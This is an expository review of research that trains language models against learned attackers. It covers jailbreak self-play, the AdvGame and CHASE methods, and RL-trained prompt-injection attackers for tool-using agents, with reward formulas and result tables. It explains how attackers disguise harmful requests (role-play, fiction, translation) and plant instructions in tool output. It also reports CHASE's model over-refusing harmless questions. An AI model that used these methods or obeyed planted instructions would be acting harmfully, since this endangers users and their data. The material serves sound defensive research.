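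### From a fixed target to alternating rounds

With a fixed target model, the best attacker has a simple formula. Let h(x) be how harmful the target model's answers to prompt x are on average, and let a₀ be the language model that the attacker started from. With a KL penalty of weight β, the attacker that maximises its reward is

a*(x) = a₀(x) · exp(h(x)/β) / Z

This is the same optimum as in Korbak and colleagues, with harm as the reward. Suppose an attacker starts out using two disguises equally often, and one draws harmful answers 90% of the time and the other 70%. With β = 0.05, the best attacker uses the more successful disguise 98% of the time. A target model trained on those attacks would see few examples of the second disguise, even though it works on most attempts.

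Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, let the attacker adapt by alternating between the two models. Both started as copies of a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand, used 1,700 for training, and first taught the attacker to turn one prompt into another with the same topic and style. One round then goes as follows:

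1. The attacker reads the prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target model answers the new prompts, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. If an answer scores below a safety threshold, its prompt counts as a successful attack. The attacker trains to produce that prompt from the older one that inspired it.
4. If an answer scores well on both measures, the target model trains to imitate it.

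After four rounds, the target model gave unsafe answers to attack prompts up to 84.7% less often than a model with little safety training.

In most rounds, Ge and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt. Under the selection rule, a successful attack then trained the attacker but gave the target model nothing to imitate, so the target model learned only from attacks it had already resisted. They partly made up for this in the first round, by also collecting answers that the model wrote after reading a safety warning, and in the last round, by sampling several answers per prompt.

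### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use one language model as both attacker and target, with different instructions for each role. They update it on new exchanges at every step, so there is no wait between rounds. They start from 26,000 undisguised requests in WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless.

1. The attacker rewrites half of the requests. It disguises harmful ones and makes harmless ones look suspicious, and should keep the original intent in both cases.
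2. The target model answers the rewritten requests and the untouched ones.
3. WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. These labels determine the rewards, and one update trains both roles.

Both roles write out private reasoning before they reply, and neither sees the other's.

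The target model's reward has two parts, one for avoiding harmful content and one for refusing only when it should. The attacker receives the opposite of both. In the table, each part is assumed to be worth one point.

| Request after rewriting | Answer | Target model's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful content | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
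| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |

The harmless requests stop the target model from winning by refusing everything. The attacker earns another reward if WildGuard labels the rewritten request the same as the original, so the attacker cannot simply replace a harmful request with a harmless one. Both roles also earn a reward for using the required format.

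The attacker and target share the same weights but are rewarded for opposite outcomes. If the target won most exchanges and training compared every reward with one shared average, nearly everything the target wrote would score above average and nearly everything the attacker wrote would score below it. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each reward only with others from the same role, and report that this was critical.

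Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. To prevent this, Self-RedTeam mixed in supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts. The original model answered each prompt and then, given the prompt and its answer, wrote reasoning that could have led to that answer. Training on these examples teaches the new reasoning format while keeping the model's old way of answering.

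### The equilibrium claim

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about a simplified game. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the target model tries to raise it. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. According to the theorem, the target model answers every possible prompt safely at an equilibrium.

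The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but one prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the target model's score at −1, so the target's equilibrium score must already be −1. But the target could score at least zero by refusing everything. Since it would gain by changing, the players are not at an equilibrium.

This argument assumes that the target model has one fixed answer to each prompt. Real models sample their answers, so the theorem can fail. Suppose a helpful, safe answer scores +1, an unsafe answer scores −1, and the target model gives each half the time on one prompt, for an average score of zero. If the attacker already holds the score to zero with a different prompt, it gains nothing by switching, and the target model gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives. The two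 are then at an equilibrium, even though the target model would still answer the first prompt unsafely half the time.

If every safe answer scores exactly zero, the theorem holds for sampled answers, but only at an exact equilibrium. If each side could still gain up to 0.01 by changing its strategy, any prompt could draw an unsafe answer up to 2% of the time. Ruling out failures more common than one in a million would require that neither side could gain more than 0.0000005, which no training run could measure.

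Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. They also note that the real rewards include terms for format and for keeping the request's intent. They treat these terms as limits on what each side may do, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits. They do not account for the supervised fine-tuning or the KL penalty, and the KL penalty keeps some probability on bad outputs even at the optimum.

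### Self-play compared with static prompts

The main experiment compares self-play to training only the target role on stored requests. Both use the same reinforcement learning and judge. Liu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on Llama-3.1-8B, and on an "abliterated" copy of that Llama model, which hardly refuses anything.

The table shows all the versions of Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns give the share of ready-made attacks that succeeded. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. The fourth column gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered, and the last gives how often a judge preferred its ordinary answers to GPT-4o's.

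| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN | HarmBench attacks | Harmless prompts answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Static prompts | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Static prompts + fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play + fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

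Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play cut the success rate of each of the three kinds of attack to between a third and three-fifths of the static version's. The fine-tuning restored ordinary ability but reversed some of the safety gain, and on DAN it removed the advantage over static prompts.

The other models show the same pattern. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after static training, followed by the rate after self-play, both with fine-tuning.

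| Target model | WildJailbreak attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | DAN | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 30.0% / 24.5% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 19.3% / 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 20.2% / 17.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 15.9% / 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 12.2% / 8.0% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 8.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 10.2% / 9.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 13.7% / 14.4% |
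| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 43.2% / 24.0% | 25.1% / 13.8% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 26.0% / 22.1% |

Self-play did better than static training on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest for every model. On DAN it was slightly worse for all but the abliterated Llama, and on HarmBench it was about the same for two models. The most consistent large gains were on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the requests that the attacker learned to disguise. The abliterated Llama improved the most, but it answered 80.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 89.4% after static training.

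The static version is also a weak baseline. It appears to have trained only on WildJailbreak's undisguised requests, while Liu and colleagues kept the disguised ones for testing. In the earlier WildJailbreak experiment, training on stored disguised prompts protected the model against held-out attacks far better than training on plain ones. That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that much of self-play's advantage could come from training on disguised prompts, whether or not a learned attacker wrote them.

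Self-play takes longer than static training but uses no extra GPU memory. A self-play run took 2 hours 43 minutes for Llama, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for static training, because the attacker's own outputs add 50% more training samples. With fine-tuning included, the two methods took about the same time for Llama, and self-play took 15% longer for Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and colleagues also tested three attacks that adapt to the target model. For Qwen2.5-14B, self-play cut the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a request, from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack that spreads a request over several turns still succeeded for 33 of 50 harmful goals, down from 38. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes single messages, so the target model never trained against multi-turn attacks. Self-play helped in these tests, but they did not include the static version, so they don't show whether it helps more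 than stored prompts would.

The classifier WildGuard supplied the training rewards and also judged many of the test answers. Liu and colleagues checked for overfitting to it by training Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and still testing with WildGuard. The model did slightly better than before on most measures. Other judges scored the adaptive attacks, so the gains probably don't come only from overfitting to WildGuard.

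### AdvGame: two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that attacker and target should not share weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to is unsafe as a target model. Sharing weights can also weaken the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama attacker refused 25% of its rewriting tasks, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less. Liu and colleagues attribute the Llama refusals to that model's general tendency to refuse too much. They defend sharing weights because it needs less memory and lets a model find its own blind spots.

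The other objection is that the two sides' goals are not exact opposites. If the attacker gains whatever the target model loses, it can win by making the target write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Self-RedTeam's rewards reduce this problem without removing it. WildGuard would probably label gibberish as harmless and as not a refusal. For a harmful request, the attacker would then get a reward of 0, compared with −2 for a refusal. So an attacker that could not get harmful content would still do better by making the target write gibberish.

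AdvGame, the method that Paulus and colleagues propose, trains two separate models and gives the attacker a goal of its own. For a harmful request, the attacker wants the target model to comply. For a harmless one, it wants the target to deflect, which means offering safe information on a related topic instead of what the user asked for. Gibberish does neither. Each step works by comparison instead of by score:

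1. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and a judge model checks that each keeps the original meaning.
2. The target model writes two answers to each faithful version. The judge picks the better deflection if the request is harmful and the more helpful answer if it is harmless.
3. The judge takes the winning answer to each version and decides which version came closer to the attacker's goal.
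4. Both models train on their own pairs of winners and losers.

The training loss is that of direct preference optimisation. For the target model p, with original p₀, winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, it is

−log s( β · [ log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The target model's loss falls as the model raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of answers. Each model generates its prompts or answers using a running average of its recent weights, which makes training steadier.

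AdvGame favours reliable attacks because the attacker has to do well against the better of two answers. If an attack produces a harmful answer one time in ten, both answers are harmful only 1% of the time, so the attacker learns little about prompts that expose rare failures.

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o judging whether the answers to the ready-made attacks were harmful. For comparison, they used Liu and colleagues' released Qwen model and trained their own Llama version from the public code. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last two rows. On ArenaHard, a test of ordinary answers, higher scores are better.

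| Measure | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
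| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| ArenaHard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam on most attacks written in ordinary language, and it kept more of the models' general ability. It was no better overall against GCG, which produces strange-looking strings that Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of scope. The Llama version also refused or deflected nearly a third of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker that could not write enough convincing examples of such prompts.

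The table also casts doubt on one of Self-RedTeam's results. Liu and colleagues reported that self-play cut DAN's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%, but the rate did not change when GPT-4o judged harm.

This comparison does not show that shared weights or opposed rewards caused the worse result. AdvGame had a budget of up to 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 48 hours), whereas a Self-RedTeam run used about 8 to 16 hours on the same type of GPU. AdvGame's judges also had 32 or 70 billion parameters, compared with seven billion for Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues then changed one part of the Qwen version at a time, and also tried a GRPO version that keeps the separate models but trains on scores.

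| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It did clearly better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak attacks (22.3% compared with 41.1%, where lower is better), but only slightly better on HarmBench and DAN. Pairwise judging and the running averages made a large difference on all three tests. No version restored only the shared weights or only the opposed rewards.

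The second row is the most direct test of co-training in any of these experiments. Its attacker rewrote each request but never learned to attack better, and training against it still produced most of the improvement. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 69.6% to 16.6%, compared with 8.5% after training against a learning attacker. The target model evidently gains a lot from seeing freshly rewritten requests. Co-training then removed about half of the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and a third of those on DAN, but made almost no difference on HarmBench.

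### Whether a changing opponent keeps attacks varied

One argument for co-training is that the attacker cannot keep repeating one trick, because the target model learns to resist it. In the example with two disguises, suppose training cuts the first disguise's success rate from 90% to 10% while the second stays at 70%. The best attacker then switches to the second disguise and uses it more than 99.99% of the time. It tries both over the course of training, but uses almost only one at a time. If the target model then forgets how to resist the first, the attacker may alternate between the two without finding a third.

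Liu and colleagues measured variety near the end of training. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, the most common tactic made up 29.8%. They summarise the spread by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. The quantity 2^H is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed target.

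Self-play avoided the worst collapse, but five of the 35 tactics still made up 99% of its attacks. Its attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of the attacker trained against a fixed target, but only about 4% more varied than those of an untrained attacker. So self-play seems mainly to have preserved variety that training against a fixed target would have removed.

Co-training may not always do even that, since the attacks in Bullwinkel and colleagues' work tended to lose variety. Wallace and colleagues train OpenAI's attacker against several different defenders at once, which favors keeping more than one strategy in use.

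More varied attacks do not necessarily produce a safer target model either. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, the attacks became less varied than in any other version. Without the extra fine-tuning, WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B 31.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% when both roles could reason. For the 7B and 14B models, however, removing the reasoning made the target slightly less safe. Because the change affected both roles, these results do not isolate the effect of variety, but they give no sign that safety increases with attack variety.

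### Equilibrium when the search is incomplete

The equilibrium theorem requires that the attacker can switch to any prompt that would work, but a trained attacker can switch only to prompts it has a realistic chance of writing. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites requests from a fixed collection, in one message, and learns only from the prompts it samples in about 200 training steps. If it never tries a certain kind of attack, neither side gets any training signal about it. Both can then stop improving, which looks the same during training as a true equilibrium.

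The target model's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it was approaching the safe behaviour described by the theorem. Yet held-out attacks from WildJailbreak still succeeded against their five finished models between 21% and 54% of the time. The target model had learned to resist its own attacker, but that attacker had missed many of the attacks that people and other programs had already found.

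Paulus and colleagues prove that the game in AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium if a model can set its answers to each prompt separately. Under that assumption, the best answer to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so a perfectly trained target model would behave the same whatever the attacker did. Real training covers only a limited number of prompts and relies on generalisation for the rest. The attacker matters because it chooses the prompts used in training, a choice that the equilibrium result assumes makes no difference.

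The gap was large for the Llama version of AdvGame. With ten attempts per request, its own attacker succeeded on 9.7% of HarmBench's harmful requests, while DAN's role-play prompts, which had been public for years, worked 42.0% of the time. Paulus and colleagues also tested three other defences on the closely related Llama-3-8B. DAN succeeded against them at most 1% of the time, although those models refused more harmless prompts. A developer could have exposed this weakness by adding a few stored role-play jailbreaks to the training prompts.

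## CHASE: one training method, learned or stored attacks

Testing whether learned attacks make better training data than stored ones requires changing only the attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues did this with CHASE. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice by the same procedure, once on attacks from a generator they had trained and once on attacks collected from PAIR, an existing method that repeatedly rewrites a request. Both sets consist of disguised requests, whereas the static version of Self-RedTeam appears to have used only plain ones.

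### An attacker without templates

The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4. It is prompted to write one rewrite of a harmful request that keeps the intent, with no sample jailbreaks or advice on how to get past a refusal. For each of 1,000 training requests, the attacker generates eight rewrites, which GRPO compares as a group. CHASE supplied no attack templates, but the attacker's original training data probably included text about jailbreaks.

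The attacker's reward is a product:

R = S · I, where S = (1 − r) · (s + c) / 2

S measures how well the rewrite gets past refusal. The value r is 1 if the target model refuses and 0 if it answers. The values s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 0 to 1. I is a second judge's rating, also from 0 to 1, of how fully the answer carries out the original request. On 100 examples, this judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average rating of three of the researchers.

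Adding S and I would let the attacker score well with harmless questions. Suppose one rewrite turns a request for help with a burglary into a question about how locks work. The target model answers in detail, so S is 0.9, but the answer hardly serves the original request, so I is 0.1. Another rewrite keeps the intent and gets a partial answer, with S at 0.4 and I at 0.5. The harmless question has the higher sum (1.0 to 0.9), but the real attack has the higher product (0.20 to 0.09). When I is close to zero, raising S barely increases the product, so the attacker gains almost nothing from better answers to the wrong question.

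The CHASE paper reports no run in which the rewards are added, but Self-RedTeam offers some evidence for the concern. It adds its reward for keeping the original intent, and its rewrites became markedly less faithful when Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone against a fixed target model. Paulus and colleagues use a stricter rule in AdvGame, where an unfaithful rewrite can never beat a faithful one.

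### Training the target model in two stages

The researchers collected about 800 rewrites that had made the target model comply, and added about 800 of the original requests, which it already refused. In the first stage, the target model wrote six answers to each prompt, and the researchers used GRPO to train it on the answers' scores. An answer that complied scored 0, while a refusal scored at least 0.55, and up to 1 if it gave reasons and pointed the user to something safe.

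GRPO works poorly here because the researchers kept a rewrite only if the target model had complied with it. Most groups therefore contain six harmful answers, which all score 0 and give no update. If the model refuses an attack once in a hundred tries, a group of six includes a refusal only 6% of the time. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the lack of updates from such groups as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on prompts that the model sometimes gets right. This is a drawback for safety training, because the model most needs correcting on the attacks that work every time. On the original requests, nearly all six answers are refusals, so training on the scores can make the refusals more polite but not more frequent.

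GRPO still raised the refusal rate on the collected attacks from 0% to 48%. *EP-GRPO* mentions a known remedy for uniform groups, which is to detect them and sample again, but this takes a lot of computation when refusals are very rare. CHASE instead adds a second stage of supervised fine-tuning. The partly trained model writes several answers to each attack at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. The researchers keep the best refusal, or have another model write one if there is none. They then train the target model to imitate these refusals, along with its own refusals of the original requests and helpful answers to ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

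The researchers used the ordinary prompts only in this second stage because the model already answered them well and would have learned little from them with GRPO in the first stage.

### Learned attacks compared with PAIR's

For the comparison, the researchers replaced the learned rewrites with attacks collected from PAIR and ran both stages again. They used five attack methods to test each model on 100 harmful requests from each of two public collections, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The methods were PAIR; TAP, which is similar to PAIR; AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts by genetic search; PAP, which applies persuasion techniques; and translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu.

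The harmfulness score comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Refusals and answers with no specific or convincing content score 0, and fully specific and convincing answers score 1. Each cell below gives the average score on BeaverTails, then on JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR's attacks | Trained on learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
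| PAIR | 0.629 / 0.705 | 0.080 / 0.195 | 0.451 / 0.565 |
| TAP | 0.575 / 0.501 | 0.522 / 0.434 | 0.310 / 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | 0.618 / 0.509 | 0.539 / 0.375 | 0.304 / 0.128 |
| PAP | 0.472 / 0.646 | 0.477 / 0.593 | 0.241 / 0.298 |
| Translation | 0.091 / 0.040 | 0.081 / 0.124 | 0.079 / 0.115 |
| **Mean of all ten** | **0.479** | **0.342** | **0.272** |

Training on the learned attacks cut the mean score by 43.2%, and training on PAIR's attacks cut it by 28.6%. That mean includes PAIR, which is a held-out attack only for the first model. Without the PAIR row, the reductions are 50.6% and 8.9%, so the difference on unfamiliar attacks is larger.

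Training on the learned attacks helped much less against PAIR, lowering its score by 28% on one dataset and 20% on the other. A simple explanation is that the learned attacker rarely wrote the kinds of prompt that PAIR produces. Markasserithodi and colleagues instead suggest that PAIR was harder to resist because it adapts to refusals over several attempts, while their attacker wrote single messages. But TAP adapts too, and its scores fell by about half after the same training. Training on stored PAIR attacks also cut PAIR's scores by 72% to 87%, so a model can learn to resist PAIR without training against it live.

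On JailbreakBench, answers to translated requests became more harmful after training, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115 as refusals fell from 92% to 77%. The model trained on PAIR's attacks shows the same rise, which suggests a shared cause, such as fine-tuning mostly in English. The scores remain low partly because translation often yields useless answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that translated requests succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7% of the time under StrongREJECT's criteria. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

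### Refusals and weaker answers

The harmfulness score can fall because the target model refuses more often or because its harmful answers get weaker. On JailbreakBench, the model trained on learned attacks refused 11% of PAIR's requests, the same rate as before training, so the whole drop in its harmfulness score, from 0.705 to 0.565, came from weaker answers.

By a rough estimate from the published refusal rates, extra refusals account for about two-thirds of the drop in the full result, and weaker answers for the rest. If the answers that got through had stayed as specific and convincing as before, the extra refusals alone would have lowered the mean from 0.479 to about 0.34. Making harmful answers less useful improves safety, but the answers may be weaker because the model became worse at answering in general. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates ordinary conversations out of 10, fell from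 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities.

StrongREJECT's ratings also shaped the attacker's reward and determined which refusals were used for fine-tuning, so an independent judge is a useful check. With JailbreakBench's own judge, no plain requests and no stored PAIR or GCG attacks written for another model succeeded against the model trained on learned attacks, but hand-written role-play jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time. When PAIR attacked the same model live, the model failed to refuse 89% of JailbreakBench's requests. The stored and live PAIR tests used different judges and success criteria, but the gap suggests that a model can resist stored attacks and still be vulnerable to a live attacker.

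### Why the model refuses fiction

CHASE's target model refused none of 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. That is an easy test, because the harmless training examples also came from Alpaca. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is harder because its 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, share vocabulary with unsafe ones. The model answered only 44.4% of them. The CHASE paper gives no figure for the model before training, but Liu and colleagues measured 92.4% for the same Llama model.

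| Type of safe question in XSTest | Answered |
|---|---|
| Private details of public figures or bodies | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Harmless targets, such as killing weeds | 28% |
| Figures of speech, such as killing time | 24% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe settings, such as video games or sports | 8% |

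The table leaves out two types of question about discrimination, which the model answered 44% and 40% of the time.

The model came to refuse fiction because of what the attacker learned. With no templates to copy, the attacker learned to use fictional scenes, invented personas and hypothetical cases because these got past refusals while keeping the harmful intent. Fine-tuning then repeatedly paired these framings with refusals. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions, with few if any stories or games that mention violence, so little or nothing taught the model that a fictional setting can be innocent. Over-refusal also rose in the WildJailbreak experiment when the training data lacked harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

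Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that these refusals are also the method's strength, since most jailbreaks in circulation use pretence. Röttger and colleagues had suggested that refusing some fictional requests might be worthwhile if it blocked simple jailbreaks. But CHASE's model gets only part of that benefit. It refuses 92% of the safe-setting questions, yet more than a quarter of the role-play jailbreaks still succeed.

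Fiction also explains less of the over-refusal than the CHASE paper implies. The paper groups harmless targets and figures of speech with fiction, but a question about killing weeds involves no story. The two types involving fiction or games account for 44 of the 139 refusals. Many of the others fit Röttger and colleagues' explanation for refusals by earlier models, which was that the models reacted to alarming words regardless of their meaning.

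Training against learned attacks can cause less over-refusal than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against a learned attacker and kept harmless prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. Their target model answered 93.6% to 95.6% of XSTest's safe questions after training, compared with 95.6% before. They used a different target model, a version of Qwen, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless prompts.

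### Further cycles

The main result comes from a single cycle, which used one stored collection of learned attacks. The researchers then ran two more cycles, each time training the attacker against the latest target model and collecting new attacks. The mean harmfulness score across the five test methods fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115.

The share of the attacker's own attempts that got past refusal rose from 51% to 76%, but the answers became much less useful, with the average score falling from 0.47 to 0.22. Counting only refusals would have made the target model appear to get worse against this attacker.

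These cycles suggest that refreshing the attacks helps, though each one also gave the target model more training. The researchers did not run PAIR again on the hardened model and retrain on the results, so it is unclear whether refreshing an existing method's attacks would help as much. They also report no MT-Bench or XSTest results for the later cycles, so the added safety may have come with even more refusals of harmless questions.

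### The missing comparison

CHASE gives good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters, because the same procedure produced very different protection against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP when the training attacks changed. It does not show that learned attacks are better than stored ones in general. The stored set came from one attack method, PAIR, whose prompts are also written by a language model. A broad collection of stored attacks from many methods and many people might have protected the target model as well or better.

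The CHASE paper also gives no MT-Bench or XSTest results for the model trained on PAIR's attacks. If that model answered far more of the safe questions than the model trained on learned attacks, part of the learned attacks' advantage would come from making the target model refuse more requests of every kind.

A fairer test would run the same two stages on the same number of disguised prompts from a broad set such as WildJailbreak. Both versions would need the same harmless lookalikes, and the final tests would need attacks that resemble neither training set. Researchers could then compare harmfulness scores between models that answer similar shares of XSTest's safe questions. A third version, trained on rewrites that Hermes 4 produced before any reinforcement learning, would show how much training the attacker adds, as a similar test in AdvGame did.

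## PIPETTE: more successful attacks, weaker protection

CHASE shows that the choice of training attacks matters, so a developer needs a way to choose between attackers. He et al. tested success rate as the criterion on prompt injection and found that training against an attacker with more successes could leave the target model less protected. Their method, PIPETTE, gives an attacker extra reward for attacks that succeed in a new way.

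### Why refusal is not enough

The target model is an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox or make a bank transfer. The tools return text from outside sources, which the agent reads alongside its user's instructions. A prompt injection in that text could make the agent forward a private file to a stranger when its task is to summarise an inbox.

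Refusing is a complete defence against a jailbreak, because the user's own request is harmful. In a prompt injection the user's request is legitimate, so an agent that stops work whenever it reads a suspicious email resists the attack but fails its user. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction, use the rest of the email and finish the task.

He and colleagues therefore measure three things. The attack success rate is the share of tasks on which the agent carries out the planted instruction. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks the agent finishes when it is attacked, and benign utility is the share it finishes when there is no attack. An agent can carry out the planted instruction and finish the user's task in the same run, so high utility under attack does not mean that the attack failed.

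He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a filter that discards any tool output it flags, against ChatInject, a stored attack that imitates the formatting chat systems use to separate messages. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent finished only 16.2% of its users' tasks, compared with 31.9% under the same attack without the filter.

### Two attackers trained by reinforcement learning

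The study compares two earlier attackers, RL-Hammer (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) and PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026, *PISmith*). Both use GRPO to train a language model that rewrites planted instructions. An attack earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the instruction and 0 otherwise. Against a well-defended agent, nearly every attempt fails, so the attempts in most groups all get 0 and produce no update.

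RL-Hammer gets around this by training the attacker on two models at once, one easy to attack and one well defended, and giving it partial credit for breaking only one. Some strategies it learns on the easy model also work on the other. In Wen and colleagues' main test, an attacker trained only on the easy model never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both succeeded on 98% of tasks. RL-Hammer also drops the KL penalty.

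PISmith needs only one target. It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's tokens are, whenever entropy falls below a set level. The bonus is largest when attacks rarely succeed. PISmith also multiplies the update from each successful attack by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) · (τ − r̄)/τ, when r̄ < τ

where r̄ is the current success rate, τ is a threshold and γ_max is the largest multiplier, for example 5. Above the threshold, γ is 1. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, ordinary GRPO pushes that attack up as strongly as it pushes the 15 failures down in total. With γ at 4, the upward push is four times as strong.

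Yin and colleagues tested the attackers on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Averaged over 13 datasets, PISmith succeeded on 87% of single attempts, RL-Hammer on 48% and plain GRPO on 5%. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the entropy bonus and to 57% without the extra weight on successes.

### More stored attacks, no better protection

He and colleagues ran both attackers for 250 steps on 560 training tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, and stored every successful attack. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 stored attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The results were closer on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith succeeded on 27.32% of the tasks with 1,783 stored attacks, and RL-Hammer on 25.18% with 1,671.

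The researchers then trained each target model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to take the actions the original agent had taken when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the planted instruction.

They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, using ChatInject and two searches that adapt to the agent, TAP and a genetic search. Each search could make about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the worst-case attack success rate (the highest of the three attacks' rates), followed by benign utility on 97 ordinary tasks. Before training, benign utility was 61.9% for Qwen and 40.2% for Llama.

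| Target model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% |

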